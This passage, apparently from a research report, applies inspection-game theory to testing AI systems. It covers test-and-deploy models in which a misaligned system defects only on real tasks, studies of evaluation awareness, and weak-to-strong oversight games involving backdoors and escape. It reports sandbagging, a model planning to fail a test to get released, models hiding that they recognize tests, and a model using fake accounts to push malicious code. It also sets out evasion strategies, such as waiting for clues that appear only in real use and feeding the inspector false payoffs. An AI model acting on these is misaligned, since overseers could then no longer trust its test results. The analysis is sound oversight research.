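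Delaying the draw helps against spies, but it helps against prediction only if the draw uses new random bits. If the inspector makes the draw on Friday with a generator seeded on Monday, an inspectee that has broken the generator already knows the result.

The simple threshold also doesn't reflect when the harm happens. The running example assumes that a violation does no harm if an inspection catches it, but reviewing a record on Friday can't undo harm done on Tuesday. As long as deterrence works, this makes no difference, and the expected loss is still 0.1 per occasion. If deterrence fails and the inspectee violates every time, the loss is 20.1 instead of 18.1. If a violation would be catastrophic, the inspector may not be willing to rely on deterrence at all.

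The inspectee also has time between the act and the review. Altering the record during that time would lower the probability of detection, and moving beyond the inspector's reach would lower the penalty. Either would raise the required inspection rate, possibly beyond 100 percent. The record therefore has to be stored where the inspectee can't write to it, and the inspector has to be sure it could still impose the penalty later.

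Some actions allow a compromise. A bank can hold every payment for a day, choose at random which ones to examine, and release the rest. The random choice comes after the decision to pay but before the money moves, so a review can still prevent the harm. However, this delays every payment, including legitimate ones, and many tasks that people give to AI systems can't be delayed.

Scheduling an inspection at random or at the last minute does not help when the inspection is a staged test. The inspectee sees the test before it acts, and may recognize it from its content.

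## What if the inspectee can tell an inspection from ordinary use?

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when an emissions test had started, so the company didn't need to know in advance when regulators would test them. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which made the case public in September 2015, the software used readings such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. On a test stand, the wheels turn but nobody steers. The cars kept within the limit for nitrogen oxides during a test but emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. The EPA's notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

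Choosing the test dates at random and keeping them secret would not have changed any of this. In the signal-accuracy formula, a was 1, so no inspection rate short of 100 percent would have been enough. The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, so the software had no test to recognize.

An inspectee can also know the inspection dates in advance because the schedule is public. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied American air monitors that sample once every six days, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. Zou used satellite measurements to compare days and found that pollution was about 1.6 percent higher when the monitors were off. The difference came mainly from periods of high pollution, when a city was in danger of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality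 warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments contributed to the difference.

This effect is far smaller than Volkswagen's, although the inspections were just as easy to predict. One likely reason is that most people who pollute a city's air, such as drivers, gain nothing from a good monitor reading.

An inspectee can also pass an inspection by behaving differently during it, even if nobody planned this. In an experiment mentioned by Kovařík and colleagues, researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to weed out those that replicated quickly, but measured replication rates only during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

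### One thousand tests and ten thousand uses

The test-and-deploy model of Kovařík and colleagues shows how much depends on whether the inspectee recognizes a test. As before, the company runs 1,000 tests on its code-writing system and releases it for 10,000 real tasks only if the tests reveal no security holes. The version here leaves out the undetectable "pretend" action discussed earlier, so the system either writes secure code or defects. A misaligned system values each hole in real use at 1 and gets zero if the company never releases it. For now, secure code is also worth zero to it.

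Suppose the system can't tell tests from real tasks and defects on each task with probability p. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p.

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is the expected number of holes it leaves if it passes. Raising p increases the second but reduces the first. The two effects balance when 1 − p = 1,000p, so the best defection rate is 1/1,001, which gives the earlier figures of a 37 percent chance of passing and about ten holes after release. If the company initially put the probability of misalignment at 50 percent, a pass lowers it to 27 percent.

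Doubling the tests to 2,000 halves the number of holes after release to five, because the system responds by halving its defection rate. The company is no more likely to catch the system, which still passes 37 percent of the time. Beyond the first few, extra tests help by making the system defect less often.

These results are sensitive to the value of secure code to the system. The formula in Kovařík and colleagues allows for other values:

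| Value of secure code to the misaligned system | Best defection rate | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Holes if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |

A system that benefits even slightly from honest work has too much to lose by defecting, so it complies throughout. One that slightly dislikes honest work almost always reveals itself, because it would rather not be released than be released and have to behave nearly all the time.

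If the system always recognizes a test, it complies 1,000 times, passes for certain and leaves 10,000 holes. As with pretending, the tests then give no evidence of how the system behaves in use. They can still show a minimum level of ability, since a system that solves a problem in a test is able to solve it, but not a maximum, because the system may have held back.

### Clues in tests and clues in real use

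Most systems will fall between always and never being able to tell a test from real use. Kovařík and colleagues consider a system that doesn't remember earlier tasks and sometimes sees a clue that shows whether the current task is a test or real. When it sees a clue, it complies if the task is a test and defects if the task is real. Without a clue, it has no evidence either way, and its best choice depends on whether clues appear in tests or in real tasks.

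Suppose that 1 percent of real tasks contain a clue that no test contains. The system can defect only when it sees the clue and comply the rest of the time. It is then certain to pass, and it leaves 100 holes. Adding tests makes no difference, because the system never defects in one.

The clues can be rare. With N tests, waiting for a clue is the system's best plan whenever at least 1 in N + 1 real tasks contains one. For 1,000 tests, that is about 0.1 percent. Adding tests lowers this threshold, so it can reduce the company's chance of catching the system. Suppose 1 real task in 2,000 contains a clue. With 1,000 tests, the system also takes a few chances on tasks without a clue, and the company catches it 39 percent of the time. With 2,000 tests, it waits for clues and the company never catches it. The number of holes after release falls from ten to five, but adding more tests doesn't reduce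 it further.

Clues that appear only in tests do much less damage. If 90 percent of 1,000 tests have a giveaway and the rest look exactly like real tasks, the company has in effect run 100 tests. It can make up for this by running ten times as many.

| Clues the system sees | 1,000 tests: chance of passing | Holes if it passes | 10,000 tests: chance of passing | Holes if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
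| None | 37% | 10 | 37% | 1 |
| In 90% of tests | 37% | 100 | 37% | 10 |
| In 1% of real tasks | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| In every test | 100% | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

The company can counter this by faking the clues that normally appear only in real use. If it puts a perfect imitation into 1 test in 1,000, a system that defects whenever it sees the clue has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests. If the company runs 10,000 tests, the system does best by defecting on about a tenth of the clues it sees, which leaves ten holes instead of 100.

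Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, prove a more general result for misaligned systems that would rather stay unreleased than comply. They assume that every signal the system might see has at least some fixed chance of appearing in each test. The system must defect after at least one of these signals, since otherwise it would prefer not to be released. Because that signal also appears in tests, the company is almost certain to see a defection if it runs enough of them, even if the signals are otherwise very informative. But the number of tests needed could be very large if the signal that triggers the defection is rare in tests.

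### Making the system forget

A system with a good memory can recognize real use without any clues in the task. If it knows that the company runs 1,000 tests and remembers doing 1,000 tasks, it can work out that the next one is real. Chen and colleagues therefore let the company make the system forget, which game theorists call imperfect recall. The company runs many copies of the system from the same starting state, or resets it after every task, which is easy with software but impossible with a factory manager. Each copy may know exactly how the scheme works, but it can't tell whether it is facing the third test, the last test or a real task.

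In this model, the company can't punish the system or restrict its actions. A misaligned system gains R from a bad action in real use and loses 1 from a good one, so it is willing to be good at most R/(R + 1) of the time. With R = 9, that is 90 percent. If the company requires a perfect record, the system passes 20 tests about 5 percent of the time and 100 tests about once in 100,000 attempts.

The company may prefer to release the misaligned system and make it behave. Suppose a good action is worth 1 to the company and a bad one is worth −1. The company can set the pass mark just below 90 percent and run a very large number of tests. The system will then take the good action just often enough to pass, and releasing it is worth nearly 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the company, compared with zero for rejecting it.

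This plan works only if the company is bound by its pass mark. A system that complied 85 percent of the time would fail, but releasing it would still be worth 0.7. If the system expects the company to release it anyway, it has no reason to reach 90 percent. Chen and colleagues prove that a company that can't commit does no better than it would by releasing only aligned systems. It can still match that result, or come very close, as long as it can make the system forget.

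Without relying on forgetting, the company could choose the number of tests at random so that the system doesn't know when testing ends. If every number from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, a misaligned system does best to defect on its first task. The company catches it unless the number drawn is zero, which happens once in 1,001 draws. But after drawing zero, the company has to release an untested system, knowing that the system will defect immediately if it is misaligned. A company that thinks misalignment is likely would rather break its commitment and run a test.

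The same problem undermines every scheme of this kind. Chen and colleagues show that if the system remembers its tests and the company can't commit, the company does no better by testing than by relying on its initial opinion of the system. Their proof assumes a limit on the number of tests, but they argue that the problem remains without one.

Forgetting works only if the company can simulate the task convincingly and recognize a bad action. Chen and colleagues suspect that both are harder for the most valuable work, such as carrying out long-term plans. A customer who wants help with a project lasting months will want the system to remember it, so a test copy would need an equally long and believable history. Chen and colleagues also leave open what happens if the system expects the company to replace it with another that has similar aims, in which case it would lose less by failing a test.

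### How well models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a real need or assessed the model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

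They summarize each model's results with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every test transcript above every real one gets 1.

The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of commercial models, the newest one scored highest:

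| Models | AUROC, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four models with public weights | between 0.78 and 0.81 |

Small differences in this table don't mean much. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions that worked well for one model could understate another's ability by as much as 0.08. In a side experiment, who wrote the transcripts also explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores, and all six models rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. The rise of 0.11 between Google's two models is harder to attribute to such effects than the rise of 0.01 between Anthropic's last two.

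Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound because asking a model directly should bring out more awareness than it would show unprompted. But a model could hide its awareness by deliberately giving wrong answers, and they didn't test for that. Their real transcripts come from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

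### Why these figures don't give a deterrence threshold

In the signal-accuracy formula, a is the chance that the inspectee's signal is right when it acts, and the formula assumes that this chance is the same in inspections and in ordinary use. The AUROC only describes how well a model ranks transcripts, so an AUROC of 0.89 does not mean that a = 0.89. Models with the same AUROC can require very different inspection rates, as three hypothetical systems show. The penalty is again 9 times the gain, so deterring an uninformed inspectee takes an inspection rate of 10 percent.

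| What the system can tell | AUROC | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Its guess is right 80% of the time, in tests and in real use | 0.8 | 31% |
| It is certain about 60% of tests and learns nothing otherwise | 0.8 | 22% |
| It is certain about 60% of real tasks and learns nothing otherwise | 0.8 | 100% |

No lower rate deters the system in the last row, for the same reason that no penalty deters an inspectee that occasionally gets reliable tips. To find the threshold, an inspector therefore needs to know how often the inspectee mistakes a test for real use when it is most confident, which the AUROC does not measure.

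AISI's 96 percent figure is also incomplete because it covers only tests. A model that always suspected a test would score 100 percent, but its suspicion wouldn't help it tell tests from real tasks. Suppose a model raises the possibility of a test in 96 percent of tests and 1 percent of real tasks, and violates whenever it has no suspicion. Deterring it then requires an inspection rate of 73 percent. If it instead raises the possibility in 80 percent of real tasks, the required rate drops to 36 percent.

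### Recognizing a test without saying so

Developers often look for evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning. This shows how often the model mentions being tested, but the model may be able to recognize tests much more often than it mentions them.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared how well six models with public weights distinguish tests internally with how often their answers show awareness of a test. They used a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to separate test questions from ordinary conversations. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. They then collected 3,000 answers from each model to questions from an honesty test, and had another model judge whether each answer showed any awareness of a test. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers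 showed none. The probe's reading for a question was also little help in predicting whether the model would mention a test in its answer.

Test questions and everyday chats differ in style and subject, so the probe may partly have detected those differences. But when the researchers strengthened the activity the probe had identified, the models they tried this on talked about tests more, which suggests that the probe had detected something relevant.

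*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of problems from a programming benchmark and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 percent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 percent of interactions. An evaluator who relied on disclosures would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

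### Acting on it

A model may recognize a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, in which case its awareness does not affect the result. To find out whether awareness matters, researchers have to vary the model's belief that it is being tested and see if its behavior changes.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that put Anthropic's models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs the instructions began with an extra sentence, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative. Inspectors also don't label real tests so plainly.

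Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, supports the idea that awareness of being tested can make a model look better than it is. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert misbehavior increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they added reasoning about being in a test.

But awareness can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with real use at OpenAI, focusing on long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved badly more often in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly.

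Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference to the results. Telling them what the test measured made a large difference, and a true description moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one. For example, a model might continue despite a warning because it thinks the test measures persistence. Kovařík and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Claude 3.7 planned to fail a biology test because a high score would have prevented its release. It then decided that the test's real purpose might be to see whether it would cheat, and gave the correct answers.

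So developers need to report more than how often a model notices a test. cheema (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's reporting on Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated safety audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the company gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

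The missing information matters when evaluators try to explain an improvement. In one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized the test. An improvement due to training should carry over to real use, but one due to recognizing the test may not.

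Averaging over more tests can't show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare a model that always behaves well in tests and never in real use with one that behaves well half the time in both. Over an equal mix of the two settings, both models behave well 50 percent of the time. An evaluator has to measure the settings separately and compare the results. In one of the paper's examples, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and the acceptable limit in real use is 10 percent. If other evidence shows that the rate is 20 points higher in real use, the model schemes 25 percent of the time there and fails.

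### Can realistic tests keep up?

Evaluators could avoid much of this problem if their tests looked exactly like real use. Kovařík and colleagues describe a race between building realistic tests and detecting them, with more capable AI helping both. They think realistic tests might become easy to build, prohibitively difficult, or something in between.

Optimists can point to tests built from real conversations. Li and colleagues discuss a method that removes the last reply from such a conversation and has the model under test write a new one. Everything the user wrote is genuine, but the earlier replies may still reveal the test because they came from another model with its own style. Li and colleagues found that traces of this style remained even when they replaced the last nine messages. A company testing its next model could reduce the problem by starting from conversations with a closely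 related model.

Evaluators also have advantages that the EPA lacked with Volkswagen. They can ask a copy of the model which tests look artificial, check its answers against its internal activity, and repair the tests it picks out. They can also make real use more like the tests by limiting the kinds of task the system accepts. Chen and colleagues' result implies that the tests don't have to be perfect. The system may get many clues about where it is, as long as every clue it could act on also appears in tests often enough.

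Pessimists reply that the evaluator has to get every detail right, because a single mistake can reveal the test to the system. A more capable system notices more details, so a test that fooled one model may not fool the next. Models also learn about tests from their training data and the internet. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model recognized a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answers. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model had worked out that it was probably being tested because the questions were unusually specific.

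The trend so far supports the pessimists. In every family of commercial models that Li and colleagues measured, newer models were better at recognizing tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. However, many of the tests in these studies are standard benchmarks that weren't designed to pass for real use, so the results don't show how well models would recognize the most realistic tests that evaluators could build.

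The pessimists' case is strongest for rare opportunities to do great harm. A company can replay thousands of ordinary coding requests, but it can't easily fake months of work inside a bank, with real employees answering messages and real money moving between accounts. If the system checks one of those details and finds it genuine, it has a clue that appears only in real use. Even if only one task in 1,001 is real, a system that can recognize it does best by waiting through the 1,000 tests, because one real task is enough for a sufficiently harmful violation.

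Some people conclude that testing will stop working for superintelligent systems and that research on better tests creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues take this possibility seriously but consider the evidence far from conclusive. The case for testing is stronger at present for short, common tasks with plenty of real records to copy, because evaluators can include almost everything the system will see in use. For long, high-stakes tasks, evaluators would first have to show that they can fake the signs of real use, and studies of evaluation awareness so far give little reason to assume that they can.

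## Does an inspectee that reasons better than the inspector break the theory?

Better reasoning alone doesn't help an inspectee defeat a sound inspection plan, because the standard theory already assumes that the inspectee reasons perfectly. At an inspection rate of 10.1 percent in the running example, a violation has an expected payoff of 0.899 − 0.909 = −0.01, while compliance has a payoff of zero. A more intelligent inspectee can work this out faster, but compliance is still its better choice.

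Worst-case guarantees hold for the same reason. An inspector with one inspection and two periods, who tosses a coin to choose between them, expects to lose at most 0.75 whichever period the inspectee picks. Better reasoning can't help the inspectee push the expected loss above that bound, because it still has to pick one of the two periods.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs to play a game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A first player who starts with 1 and then always brings the count to 6, 11 and 16 beats any opponent. More capable models generally wrote better programs until they found this strategy, after which extra ability made no difference.

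In chess, by contrast, a perfect strategy exists but nobody has computed it, so better players keep winning. Large inspection games can have the same problem. An inspector that can compute only an approximate plan should rely on the limit it can prove on that plan's losses, since a more capable inspectee may find a response that the inspector's search missed.

A more capable inspectee therefore harms the inspector mostly by finding actions the inspector hasn't listed or by learning when inspections will come. It can also defeat an inspector who relied on it to make mistakes.

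### Modelling mistakes

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two systems in use in the United States: ARMOR, which schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS, which assigns air marshals to flights. The theory behind both assumes that the attacker observes the defender's mixed strategy and then responds optimally. Real people often don't respond optimally, so later work tried to model their errors.

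The most common model is quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If U_j is the expected payoff of action j, the probability of choosing it is

e^(λU_j) / (the sum of e^(λU_k) over all available actions k).

λ measures how rational the player is. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. When λ is above 0, the player makes mistakes that lose a lot of payoff less often than mistakes that lose a little.

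In the running example, violating has an expected payoff of 1 − 10q and complying has a payoff of zero, so the probability of a violation is 1/(1 + e^(λ(10q − 1))).

| λ | Chance of violation at an 11% inspection rate | At a 20% rate | Best inspection rate | Inspector's expected loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 12% | 38% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 38% | 0.7% | 23% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.7% | almost 0 | 12% | 0.12 |

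An inspectee that makes mistakes of this kind is harder to deter than one that reasons better. It sometimes violates even when complying would leave it better off, so the inspector has to make violating a much worse choice than complying.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Beyond Best Response*, using a game where a defender protects a computer network with decoys. In one eight-machine network, the defender's best achievable payoff was −49 against a near-perfect attacker and −51 against a moderately confused one (λ = 0.5). The defender did better than −49 only against an almost random attacker (λ = 0.1).

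### Going below 10 percent

Other mistakes do let the inspector save money. One is anchoring, a tendency to see probabilities as more even than they are (Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski, 2022, *Sequential Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*). With two possibilities, inspection or no inspection, anchoring pulls the inspectee's estimate of q towards one half.

Suppose the inspectee's estimate is 10 percent of the way from the true inspection rate to one half, so it perceives a rate of 0.05 + 0.9q. The inspector can then lower the true rate to 6 percent. The inspectee estimates the rate at 10.4 percent and complies, and the inspector loses 0.06 per occasion instead of 0.1.

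If the inspectee doesn't make this mistake, a violation has an expected payoff of 0.94 − 0.54 = 0.40, so it violates every time. The inspector's expected loss is then 0.06 + 0.94 × 20 = 18.86. The inspector was risking this to save 0.04, which is worthwhile only if the chance that the inspectee lacks the bias is below about 1 in 470.

Experiments support the idea that people overreact to the risk of being caught. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, fitted a formula to the choices of online workers who played attackers in a simple game. For one extra point of reward, these players would accept only about 3.8 percentage points more risk of meeting a guard. A player who maximized expected payoff would accept 6.4 percentage points more, starting from a reward of 5, a penalty of −5 and a 30 percent chance of a guard.

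Some models assume instead that the follower looks only a few steps ahead. Kroer and colleagues suggest this for opportunistic criminals, and for biological processes such as evolution, which don't plan. Their robust version allows for errors in the leader's estimate of how the follower values the positions it can see. But it still assumes the leader knows how many steps the follower looks ahead, so it doesn't protect against a follower that looks further. A developer who tests an AI system assuming it considers only the current task has the same problem. A system that plans further ahead may behave well through 1,000 tests in order to misbehave after release.

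AI systems also make mistakes, which an inspector could measure. But a newer model may not make the same mistakes as the one it replaces, and a capable inspectee might fake mistakes to make the inspector relax.

### What a robust plan costs

The inspector can instead prepare for mistakes without relying on them. Pita, John and colleagues (2012) propose a method called MATCH in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. The defender plans for an attacker that takes its best option, but limits the harm if the attacker does something else. If a mistake lowers the attacker's payoff by 2, it may lower the defender's payoff by at most 2β, where the defender chooses β.

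In the running example, violating when q is above 10 percent reduces the inspectee's payoff by 10q − 1 and the inspector's by an extra 20(1 − q). With β = 10, MATCH therefore requires 20(1 − q) ≤ 10(10q − 1), or q ≥ 25 percent. With β = 1, q would have to be at least 70 percent.

| Plan | Inspection rate | Loss if the inspectee is anchored | Loss if it reasons perfectly | Loss if it always violates |
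|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on anchoring | 6% | 0.06 | 18.86 | 18.86 |
| Just above the threshold | 10.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18.08 |
| MATCH with β = 10 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 15.25 |
| Always inspect | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every plan except the first is safe against an inspectee that reasons perfectly. The higher rates protect against one that reasons badly or whose payoffs the inspector has misjudged.

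Against people, modelling the mistakes they make can work better than this kind of caution. MATCH had beaten an earlier plan based on quantal response, but Nguyen and colleagues then improved the model of human choice and tested it on 547 people. Against online workers, the plan based on the improved model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 games and significantly worse in one. It led the best of three improved versions of MATCH by only five games to three.

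They also recruited current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, who played more rationally than the online workers. Against them, the new plan, still based on the online workers' data, beat a plan that assumed perfect rationality, though its advantage over MATCH was more limited. So a model of human error can carry over to more rational people, but this is weak evidence about an AI system that calculates its payoffs exactly.

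Planning for mistakes can also improve results against many kinds of opponent while losing little against the rest. Rahman and colleagues tested one fixed plan, designed for an attacker with λ = 2, against 18 kinds of attacker in a 16-machine network. It beat the standard plan against 12, roughly tied against two, and lost narrowly, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against four that usually or always picked a single best target. The standard plan left five machines equally attractive and depended on the attacker choosing one that suited the defender, but a slightly noisy attacker spreads its attacks over all five. The running example has the same weakness at exactly 10 percent, where a quantal inspectee violates half the time whatever its λ.

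### Teaching the inspector false payoffs

An inspector who doesn't know the inspectee's payoffs may try to learn them by watching how it responds to different inspection rates. A strategic inspectee can then act as if it had different payoffs.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two sites. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 at either site, while the attacker gains 3 at site A or 1 at site B. If it fails, neither side gains or loses anything. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker's expected gain is then 3/4 at either site, and if it attacks A, the defender's expected loss is 1/4.

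Now suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the sites are equally attractive and guards each half the time. An attack on A is now worth 3/2 to the attacker, and the defender loses 1/2, so the lie has doubled both figures. The defender can't detect it, because an attacker who really valued the sites equally could behave the same way.

Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this type, a deceptive attacker can do no better than to get the defender to play the strategy that minimizes the defender's own worst-case loss. The defender could have computed that strategy without knowing anything about the attacker. Learning from an attacker that lies may therefore be useless, but in this model it leaves the defender no worse off than planning for the worst case.

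The proof requires the attacker to keep pretending, and an inspectee that stops can do more damage. Suppose the inspector gradually lowers its inspection rate from 10.1 to 1 percent as long as it finds no violations. The inspectee complies until the rate reaches 1 percent, then violates every time. On average it commits 99 undetected violations before an inspection catches one, for an expected profit of 99 − 9 = 90, and the missed violations cost the inspector 1,980.

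If the inspector never lets its inspection rate fall below 5 percent, the average falls to 19 violations and the profit to 10. If the rate never falls below 10 percent, the expected profit is zero. An inspector can safely raise its rate after bad behavior, but after good behavior it shouldn't lower the rate below what the highest plausible ratio of gain to penalty requires.

This trick also takes patience, because the inspectee gives up gains now for larger ones later. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) relies on this to study how a leader can learn from a follower that cares less about the future than about the present. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) notes that the earlier result requires the follower to be less patient than the leader. It finds that when both are equally patient, an uninformed leader can still learn effectively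 in most games, but not all. It's hard to say how patient an AI system would be.

The inspector also cannot count on a good lie being hard to find. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in several versions of the learning problem, the follower can always compute fake payoffs that are optimal or nearly optimal.

### Making the lie unprofitable

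A leader can reduce the incentive to lie by committing in advance to how it will use what it learns. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two areas. A poacher is equally likely to be type A, which values a successful hunt in area 1 highly, or type B, which values both areas equally. If both types behaved honestly, the ranger would get 0.5 from type A and 0 from type B, averaging 0.25. But type A gains by imitating type B, which reduces the ranger's average to 0.

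The ranger can fix this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than area 2 whenever the poacher behaves like type B. A real type B then hunts in area 2. A type A imitating type B has to hunt there too, which is worse for it than being honest. The ranger's average recovers to 0.2475, so the ranger loses almost nothing by preventing the lie.

In larger games, finding the best such policy can be computationally very hard. The policy also works only if the ranger has listed the possible types and the poacher keeps imitating the type it chose.

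How much a follower's lying hurts the leader depends on the game. In the randomly generated games of Gan, Xu and colleagues, a leader who believed a deceitful follower usually lost little. In the security games of Gan, Guo and colleagues, the loss was also small until they added a possible attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. Other attackers could then imitate that one, and the defender lost much more by ignoring the deception. In one example in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026), the follower's manipulation even helps the leader, because it partly corrects an error in the leader's estimation method.

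How much the inspectee can gain also depends on the inspector's learning rule. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), when payoffs are common knowledge, a manipulator can't gain more from a learner with vanishing swap regret than it could by openly committing to a strategy first. A learner has vanishing swap regret if, in hindsight, it would have gained almost nothing by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used it. In the running example, an inspectee that could commit first would violate just under 5 percent of the time, which is rare enough that inspecting isn't worthwhile. It would gain almost 0.05 per occasion, and the inspector would lose almost 1. But the inspector can use such a learning rule only if it eventually finds out about the violations it missed.

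### Measuring oversight across a capability gap

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. They used four games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer through discussion and votes. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and picks the correct side. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard looks for it. In Wargames, a fictional AI system tries to escape from its company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides who won.

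They played up to 14 models against each other in both roles and gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a probability of winning. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with general ability.

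The lines also give an estimate of the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has an even chance against a Houdini 400 general points above it, and each general point adds one point of skill in both roles. With one intermediate model halfway between them, the Guard at each step has a 200-point skill advantage and wins 76 percent of the time, so the chance of winning both steps is 58 percent. With three steps it falls to 56 percent, because the extra chance of failure outweighs the easier games.

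The table shows the estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | How skill changes with general ability | Estimated oversight success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about the same | 9.4% |

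Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues also report that success falls further as the gap grows.

These percentages are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, far behind the best models of 2026. The straight lines may not continue, since skill can level off, as it did in the counting game.

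The estimates aren't detection probabilities either, because in Backdoor Code the Guard also wins if the Houdini's program doesn't work. More capable Houdinis won more often because they wrote more working backdoors. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no more likely to escape notice, so the study gives little evidence that stronger models were better at hiding things. Many of the backdoors in the game were obvious to people, and real attacks could be much subtler because they can involve several files.

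The Houdinis were also following instructions to misbehave, with no penalty to deter them, so these games don't show how often an inspectee would choose to violate. But if a real inspector's detection probability were as low as 9.4 percent, no inspection rate would deter the inspectee in the running example.

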